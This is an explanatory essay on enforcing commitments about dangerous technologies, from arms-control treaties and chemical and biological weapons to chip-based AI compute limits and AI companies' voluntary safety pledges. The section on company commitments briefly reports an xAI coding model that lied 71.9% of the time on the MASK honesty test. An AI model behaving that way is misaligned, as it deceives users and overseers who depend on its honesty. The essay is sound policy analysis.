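# Enforcing technology commitments that are often breached, and designing regimes that survive the breaches

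## What counts as a commitment, a breach and enforcement

States and companies accept rules on technologies that can do great harm, such as nuclear material, toxic chemicals, pathogens, industrial pollutants and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some then break those rules. The study of enforcement covers who notices a breach, who decides that it took place, who acts on it, and whether they act early enough to matter. It draws on international law, arms control, environmental policy and the regulation of companies. Writers in these fields sometimes use the same terms differently, so this section starts with a few definitions.

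A commitment is a rule that a state or company has accepted, whether by treaty, law, licence or public pledge. A company accepts a law by doing business where it applies, even if the company did not choose the law. A breach is doing what a commitment forbids or failing to do what it requires, whether deliberately or not. A laboratory that forgets to file a required safety report and a government that builds a banned weapons plant in secret are both in breach. A regime consists of the rules and the bodies and procedures that monitor, judge and enforce them. Enforcement is whatever anyone does to deter, stop, punish or correct a breach.

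### Kinds of commitment and who can enforce them

Commitments on dangerous technology come in five main kinds, which differ mostly in who can act when someone breaks them.

| Kind of commitment | What it is | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | An agreement between states | The other parties, alone or together; in some cases the UN Security Council |
| Statute | A law that a legislature has passed | Regulators, prosecutors and courts |
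| Licence condition | A requirement attached to a permit | The licensing authority, which can suspend or withdraw the permit |
| Voluntary pledge | A public promise with no legal duty behind it | Nobody directly, though customers, investors and the press can apply pressure |
| Company safety framework | A company's own policy on when it will test, restrict or halt its products | The company's managers and board, who can also rewrite it |

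A statute can give a pledge or a framework legal force. If it requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, a regulator can punish departures from it. A company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices may also break the law on deception, but the authority is then enforcing that law, and the pledge is only evidence.

Treaties are unusual among commitments because their parties are sovereign, which makes them difficult to enforce. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2009) defines a treaty as a formal agreement, usually written, between sovereign states. Within a country, a majority can legitimately impose a rule on a minority that dislikes it, and regulators and courts then apply the rule to everyone. According to *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000), international rules come from bargains among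 sovereign equals and rest, with few exceptions, on each state's consent. No authority stands above the parties, so if one of them breaks the agreement, the others must enforce it themselves, and each has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile.

International organisations can help enforce commitments, but their powers are limited. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements for technologies with both civil and military uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, can refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council but has no power to act on it. The Security Council can impose sanctions or use military force unless one of its five permanent members objects. Each member state must then carry out any sanctions at home.

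The START treaties, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had even less enforcement machinery. Their joint commissions decided by consensus, so they could not act without both sides' agreement. When Russia suspended its participation in New START, the latest of these treaties, in February 2023, the United States responded on its own and revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June.

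Proposed AI treaties also leave enforcement to their member states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would have members apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and would let them go on to disrupt a dangerous AI project by other means.

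### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that conduct matches the rule, whatever the cause. Effectiveness is how far the rule changed conduct or reduced the harm it was meant to address. Compliance is a poor measure of effectiveness, though people often use it as one, because a state that promises only what it would have done anyway complies fully even though the rule has had no effect.

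Russia came close to this under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions that measured each country's cuts against its 1990 emissions. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, explains that Russia's emissions fell when the Soviet economy collapsed after 1990. By the time Russia ratified the protocol, it had already made huge reductions for reasons unrelated to any legal commitment.

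Such cases are common because states write the treaties they will have to keep, so they have an incentive to set limits close to their current conduct. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the level of the industry's demand. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but conduct hardly changed. Even that compliance may have been partly false, since Raustiala notes later evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data to appear within the quotas.

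A law can also have an effect while it is being breached. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the limits in the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s its ozone levels could exceed the federal limit on 180 days in a year; the official estimate for 1999 was fewer than 60. Other causes may have contributed, but few people would conclude from the city's poor compliance that the law did nothing.

Judging a rule's effectiveness requires knowing what would have happened without it, which can rarely be observed directly. Montana came close in the 1990s, when it dropped its daytime speed limit and asked drivers only to be reasonable. Most residents drove much as before. The share of drivers above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, though most of these drivers were from out of state and the missing limit may have attracted some of them. The old limit seems to have restrained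 the fastest drivers, even though Americans routinely exceed speed limits.

When a single actor could use a technology to cause a catastrophe, the definition of effectiveness has to include harm as well as conduct, because a rule might change almost everyone's conduct without reducing the danger. Raustiala prefers to measure effectiveness by changes in conduct alone, since too many other factors determine whether the underlying problem gets solved, and that approach is sensible for air pollution.

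### From rule to repair

Dealing with a breach takes five steps:

1. The rule states what the parties must do, clearly enough for others to recognise a breach.
2. Detection turns up signs that a party has broken the rule. Much of it comes from verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment, and some of it comes from informers or from luck.
3. A finding is an authoritative decision that a breach has or has not taken place.
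4. The response is what a regulator or the other parties do about it.
5. Repair brings conduct back within the rule and mends the weakness that let the breach happen.

In Wasil and colleagues' account, Iran's nuclear programme passed through all of these stages. The rule was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Detection came in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group exposed the secret work. The IAEA then inspected, found Iran in violation of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The repair was a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections, and the other side agreed to lift economic sanctions. But the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept complying at first, then gradually stopped.

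A regime can also fail much earlier. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors spoke out. In other regimes, enforcing a rule and interpreting it may merge. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the secretariat passes reports of a breach to a committee, which makes a recommendation, and the parties then meet to decide what to do. Meyer observes that by deciding, the parties also settle what the rule requires in future.

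For AI, the later steps are less developed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They acknowledge that their analysis ends at detection and leaves the response open.

The party in breach can keep working while these steps are under way. Breakout time is the time a party needs, from the start of a breach, to reach the dangerous capability. The time margin is breakout time minus the time needed to detect the breach, make a finding and respond. If the margin is negative, even a severe response arrives too late.

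### Why AI agreements count chips

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through a program and adjusting billions or even trillions of internal numbers until the output improves. This work consists of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number used measures the size of the training run. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI rule applies.

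Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can predict this with confidence before the system is trained. The threshold uses computation as a substitute because it is relatively easy to define and count.

A rule about computation soon becomes a rule about the chips that perform it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why chips suit the purpose:

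- Large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre with a heavy power supply, which makes it detectable.
- A government can keep a physical object out of someone's hands, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to withhold.
- Inspectors can measure computing power and check what an owner reports.
- A handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

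The supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors.

Because chips differ in speed, regulators need a common unit. An H100-equivalent expresses a quantity of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power; the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI, which uses the unit to track the industry, counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents in *AI Chip Sales* because it performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second. Epoch AI compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use a 16-bit format, in which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second.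 The choice usually makes little difference, but both versions rely on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

FLOP measures an amount of computation and H100-equivalents measure the speed of doing it, so a limit on one can support a limit on the other. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 1e24 FLOP and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. An illegal training run on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 1e24 FLOP, even running constantly at the chips' rated 16-bit speed.

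Better algorithms weaken chip controls because they achieve the same result with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would also restrict some AI research. An entirely new method that needed few chips could escape chip controls.

### An invented agreement, and two separate aims

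Four of the real proposals listed by Koopmanschap and Barten include a total ban on training above some size. The threshold is 1e24 FLOP in one, 1e25 in another and 1e27 in the other two, a thousandfold range. An invented agreement with fixed numbers is easier to reason about.

In a hypothetical agreement, twenty states cap AI training at 1e26 FLOP, and danger is assumed to begin at ten times the cap, 1e27 FLOP. One of the twenty hides 100,000 H100-equivalents from the others. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and progress in algorithms would keep changing that scale.

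The hidden stock would be large but plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the cheating state would need to hide about half of one percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of that size would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out.

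A regime for such a technology aims to reduce both the number of breaches and the harm from each one, and it can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose nineteen of the twenty states keep to the cap and the other secretly trains a system with 1e27 FLOP. Compliance is 95%, but the dangerous system exists. If instead all twenty states cheat, but each runs short of unmonitored chips and stops at 2e26 FLOP, they have all reached only a fifth of the danger line, even though compliance is zero.

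Total harm is the number of breaches multiplied by the average harm of each, so a regime that prevents nine breaches in ten does not reduce total harm if the remaining ones are ten times as harmful on average. This is plausible, because heavy penalties may deter careless and half-hearted cheats but not the most determined, who hide their breaches better and attempt larger ones. By contrast, setting the cap well below the danger line makes small breaches less dangerous but does not by itself deter cheating, and if small breaches become routine, the other parties may see little point in keeping the rule.

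A breach-tolerant regime is built so that a single breach, even an undetected one, is unlikely to cause catastrophe or bring the regime down. It usually has several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This works only if the safeguards do not all fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards at once. Under the invented agreement, a state could cause one by withdrawing, sending the inspectors home and switching off the monitoring equipment on the same day.

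## How often treaties are broken, and why

Nobody knows how often states keep their treaty commitments. The international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" almost all of the time, and other writers often repeat the line. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) knew of no evidence for this claim and doubted that anyone could collect any. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no sensible way to weigh the borders it respected against the two invasions.

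Researchers have made more progress on why states break treaties than on how often they do. They mainly disagree about whether most breaches are honest failures, which other states should help to fix, or deliberate violations, which other states need to punish.

### The managerial view

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes explicitly assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties, and they give several reasons. Officials have little time, so they usually follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. States negotiate the treaties that bind them, so the final text already reflects much of what they want. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law, as people do.

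On this view, calculated cheating is rare and most breaches have one of three other causes. The first is ambiguity. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether that still counted as the edge. The United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work, although it had promised not to hide things deliberately from Soviet satellites.

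States may also lack the capacity to comply. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests, but cutting sulphur dioxide means changing what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and scientific expertise. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs, which destroy ozone, as the treaty required. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that they generally could not do so without technical help. Rich states have similar problems. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its nuclear weapons programme, although both countries had export controls meant to prevent this.

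Finally, large changes take time. The START agreement gave its parties seven years to make their cuts, so in the third year their arsenals would still be far above the final limits even if everyone was on schedule.

Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend better ways of settling disputes about what a rule means, money and technical help for states that lack capacity, and more openness about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and likely to be of uncertain effect, so they would reserve them for egregious breaches. They would rely mainly on persuasion. The other parties ask the suspected state to explain itself and answer each excuse in turn, until it must either comply or break the rule openly.

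The best example offered for persuasion involves a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Soviet officials claimed that it tracked objects in space. After years of argument they admitted that it broke the ABM Treaty and agreed to dismantle it, and the treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had also threatened to hold up future arms agreements, which the Soviet Union wanted, until the matter was settled, so it is difficult to say how much persuasion achieved by itself.

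Chayes and Chayes also argue that a regime only needs to keep breaches at an acceptable level, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. That standard was reasonable for Krasnoyarsk, because one radar in the wrong place did not threaten American security. It is a poor guide when a single breach could cause a catastrophe, and they expect states to demand stricter compliance as the stakes rise.

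### The enforcement view

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but think their opponents have drawn the wrong lesson from it. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts and finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier music. States can similarly keep compliance high by choosing treaties that require little of them.

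They call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They then use a model of two countries with 100% tariffs to show why deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Both countries gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still, for a while, by raising its own tariff while the other keeps to the deal. If one cheats, the other can punish it by returning to high tariffs for a number of periods. In simplified form, cheating does not pay if:

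G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here G is the extra gain from cheating for one period, L is what the cheater loses in each period of punishment, and n is the number of those periods. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of benefit received a period from now, which Downs and colleagues set at 0.95. The bracket is then about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment.

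As tariff cuts get deeper, G grows faster than L, so the punishment has to last longer. In one example, a 5% cut needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The penalty should therefore be based on what the cheat stood to gain, which may be much more or much less than the harm to the other party. The calculation also assumes that the breach is noticed. If the other side notices only half the time, the expected penalty is halved, and some treaties that looked stable no longer are.

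The historical evidence fits this model fairly well. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet long-range land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building. SALT II would have let total nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Trade rules have become more demanding, and their enforcement has become stronger too. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

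START is harder to explain, because it cut the strategic nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by about 40% with little provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They may be right, but if they can explain away deep treaties like this, their theory becomes difficult to disprove.

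Many breaches were deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, negotiated after the First World War, Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each about 20% heavier than announced. Both countries understood the limit and were able to weigh their ships. Governments broke GATT rules mainly because farmers and other organised groups wanted protection. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions often failed to restrain their fishing fleets because they expected other countries not to restrain theirs.

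Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. Treaties from 1954 onwards limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to measure and ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that a ship pumps overboard, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule probably needed both, since inspection alone would not have made the expensive tanks worth buying, and the threat of detention would have had little effect if officials couldn't tell which ships to detain.

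The managerial view best explains breaches from which the state gains little, such as missing reports. The enforcement view is more convincing when a breach brings a large advantage, as it might with a powerful weapon or AI system. Neither view explains everything, and Downs and colleagues themselves think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

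### Do treaties change states, or attract states that would comply anyway?

When treaty members behave better than non-members, the treaty may not be the reason. Researchers call this the selection problem. The best-known dispute about it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreement. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other current transactions.

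Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly records for up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. States that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's agreement restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for states that had not. Beth Simmons had analysed the same records in 2000, controlling for measurable differences between the countries, and estimated that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, about half of the raw gap.

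But some differences, such as how firmly a government is committed to open markets, are hard to measure. A firmly committed government is more likely to accept Article VIII, and more likely to avoid restrictions whether it accepts or not. Von Stein compares this to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. If mostly sick people choose the drug, comparing their health with everyone else's is a poor test of whether it works.

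The timing also made her suspicious. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed, and their conduct in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. This is unsurprising, because the IMF usually encouraged its members to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. When she used a statistical model meant to correct for unmeasured differences, the estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points.

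Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, but signing also puts its reputation at stake, which may stop it from breaking its commitment later. They added that some states may have lifted their restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, which would make the improvement before signature partly an effect of the treaty.

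Simmons and Hopkins also found problems in von Stein's statistics. She had changed several things at once, including how the model handled the time since a country's last restriction. With everything else in her model held constant, correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect of signing from 13.7 to 9.8 points for states that were still imposing restrictions, and from 16.4 to 12.9 points a year later. Simmons and Hopkins argue that her model was unsound, and when they instead compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they got results close to the original ones.

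The treaty probably had some effect, though much less than the difference between members and non-members suggests. Currency rules are also a fairly easy case because the IMF steered countries towards signing when they were ready, whereas a treaty on a dangerous technology has to bind states that would rather stay outside it.

### What 224 studies found

The widest survey of the evidence is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to an article for Democracy Without Borders by Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project. The team then combined the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

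These studies measured very different things, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An effect of 4 with a standard error of 2 has a Z-statistic of 2, and so does an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10. Researchers can use this method to pool studies of child labour with studies of trade, but it is better for judging whether a treaty had an effect than how large the effect was.

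Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* reports no measurable effects for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. GATT had some of the largest benefits outside its own field, with studies linking it to less child labour and easier migration.

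Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties with enforcement mechanisms were another exception to the general failure. The finding supports Downs and colleagues, but it faces the same selection problem as Article VIII. States may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already want a treaty to work, in which case their prior support could explain the success attributed to enforcement. The survey also partly supports the managerial side. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary on vaccine agreements, reports the team's finding that successful treaties worked partly by changing what states regard as normal conduct. It also reports their finding that enforcement was the main feature negotiators could adjust to make treaties work better.

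The survey is weakest on the treaties that matter most here. It covers only treaties among three or more countries, which leaves out START and the other agreements between Washington and Moscow. The team also acknowledges that researchers have studied some fields too little to show benefits, so "no measurable effect" may mean only that nobody has measured the effect well. A treaty meant to prevent one rare disaster is especially hard to evaluate this way, because the disaster may not appear in the data whether or not the treaty works.

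### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Averages also obscure the worst breaches, because there are few of them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded the biological weapons programme it had just agreed to give up. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague for use as weapons.

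Soviet leaders broke the Biological Weapons Convention because they wanted a military advantage and had little reason to expect to be caught, since the convention had no inspections. Some of the Soviet programme's scientists later said they had believed the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Their claim is hard to weigh, because people who break a rule often say that everyone else was breaking it.

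The first public sign that the Soviet Union was breaching the Biological Weapons Convention came in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued after the Soviet Union joined the convention.

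Russia then agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to suspect sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years and Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The convention itself remained weak. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose companies' confidential information.

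Managerial tools probably would not have stopped this programme. The rule against making such weapons was clear enough, and the Soviet Union had ample scientific capacity, which it was using to break the treaty.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of attack. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people that August, the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

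But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons in the civil war. They dropped chlorine on areas held by rebels and used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. They probably used gas because it could drive fighters and civilians out of places that an overstretched army struggled to take by other means. Chlorine was also useful because it is an ordinary industrial chemical. Syria could legally keep it for civilian purposes, although the convention forbade using it as a weapon.

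These breaches were much harder to hide than the Soviet ones because they had victims. Doctors, survivors and videos provided early evidence, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, collected samples and testimony. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the government for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia, Syria's ally, then used its Security Council veto to end the investigation.

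The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after another chemical attack. In 2021 the members of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. This was a mild penalty for a government that had already survived sanctions and air strikes. When that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help find and destroy the remaining chemical weapons.

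Syria was in breach of the convention for years, but the convention still led it to give up most of a large stockpile that it would otherwise have kept through the rest of the war.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Real breaches often have several causes, but it helps to separate them because they call for different responses.

| Cause | Signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The party acts fairly openly and defends a plausible reading of the rule | Agree on an interpretation, or ask a neutral body for one |
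| Incapacity | Reports are late or missing, laws exist but nobody applies them, and the party welcomes help | Provide money, training and a realistic timetable |
| Temptation | A capable party hides its conduct, changes its story and stands to gain a lot | Make detection more likely and the penalty larger than the gain, or block access to what the party needs |
| Fear that others cheat | The party points to its rivals and prepares to match them | Give all sides credible evidence about each other's conduct |
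| Domestic politics | The breach helps an organised group, often near an election or in a recession | Put pressure on that group, compensate it, or allow a limited exception at a price |
| A changed situation | The party complied for years, then asks for new terms or talks of leaving | Renegotiate, or suspend part of the rule for a fixed time |

Sanctions can make a breach worse when a country lacks the means to comply. Suppose a country needs fifty inspectors to enforce a treaty at home but can afford only ten. If sanctions cost it the salaries of five, it has only five left and complies even less. Its officials may also stop reporting problems that would bring more punishment.

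Technical help does not stop a state that is cheating deliberately. Better laboratories and training would have made the Soviet biological programme more dangerous. Long talks about what a rule means can also give a cheating state time to finish the work, and punishing a state that fears its rivals may convince it that the treaty is a trap. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders deliberately keep trade penalties modest because they expect domestic politics to require an occasional breach of their own, so a proposal for tougher penalties may fail even when everyone understands the problem.

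A state that cheats also has good reason to claim that it misunderstood the rules or couldn't afford to comply. Offering help is a useful test of such excuses. Suppose one of the twenty states in the invented agreement reports 100,000 fewer H100-equivalents than its import records suggest. It may have used a different counting method, or its officials may have lost track of chips that private companies resold. The other parties can offer a common method and send people to help with the count. An honest state would usually accept, though it might refuse to let foreigners into a military site, so a refusal is evidence of cheating but not proof. The other parties should also ask for the disputed computing centres to be shut down during the count, because the argument over Krasnoyarsk took years and an illegal training run might need much less time.

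## How often AI companies break their commitments, and why

Nobody has a reliable breach rate for AI companies or for states. Most of the companies' commitments are voluntary pledges or internal policies, no official body rules on whether a company has kept them, and much of the relevant conduct is not public. Researchers have instead measured how much evidence of good conduct the companies publish, which is easier.

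### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories promised to:

- test their systems for dangerous behaviour
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
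- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- apply AI to major social problems

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of these promises. The four indicators for the commitment on risks to society, for example, are whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

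The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weights are the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

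The paper gives that last result as 17% in the abstract but 23% in the main text. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company that scores zero in one place and full marks in another. The average is low either way, but it is based on three indicators, and one company's score can change it by six percentage points.

A low score means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret from thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure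 is evidently possible.

The scores can also be too generous. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make no such models got the points automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that anyway because it is good advertising.

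Early signatories did better than later ones. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. This is the selection problem again, and the study does not show how much signing changed any company's behavior.

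### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The White House data stop at the end of 2024, before most of the models and disputes that matter now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

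| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. Four companies received lower overall grades than in the previous edition, from winter 2025, and only Meta received a higher one. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military work, so the lower grades may partly reflect a harder test.

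Most of the index measures how good a company's safety practices are, and a company can get a poor grade without breaking any promise. But the index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. All four had also banned military uses of their systems, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

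The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and on another for answering the institute's survey. Mistral, a French company that publishes its model weights, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

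These objections matter more for the grades than for the weakened pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume official reports are true.

### Four ways a company commitment fails

Company commitments fail in at least four ways, and only the first is a breach in the ordinary sense. Several of the examples below come from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to company safety policies. The companies dispute some of these examples.

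In an **open breach**, a company does what its own rule forbids. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a policy against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a standard test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counts this as ignoring the rule, and argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with models that act on a user's behalf.

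**Late performance** means that a company does what it promised, but after the date when it mattered. xAI published its August policy six months late. It had promised the policy at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, but by the deadline had published only a draft made up mostly of placeholders. In February 2026 Google released an updated reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model and told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model covered the update. A week later Google published separate safety documentation for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher believes this model had been powering the updated mode all along. If so, the public documentation was a week late. Google said it had done additional safety evaluations before the launch.

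**Vague wording.** Some promises are too vague for any conduct to clearly violate them. In the White House text, companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, and Wang and colleagues question whether promises this general mean anything. Even a rule that looks precise can be disputed when a company has to apply it. OpenAI's policy requires extra safeguards for models with high cyber capabilities, but when the company released such a model in February 2026, it called the wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards against misaligned behaviour were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts concluded that the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the question before release.

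A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it before it takes effect. Outsiders who measure compliance will then find no breach.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

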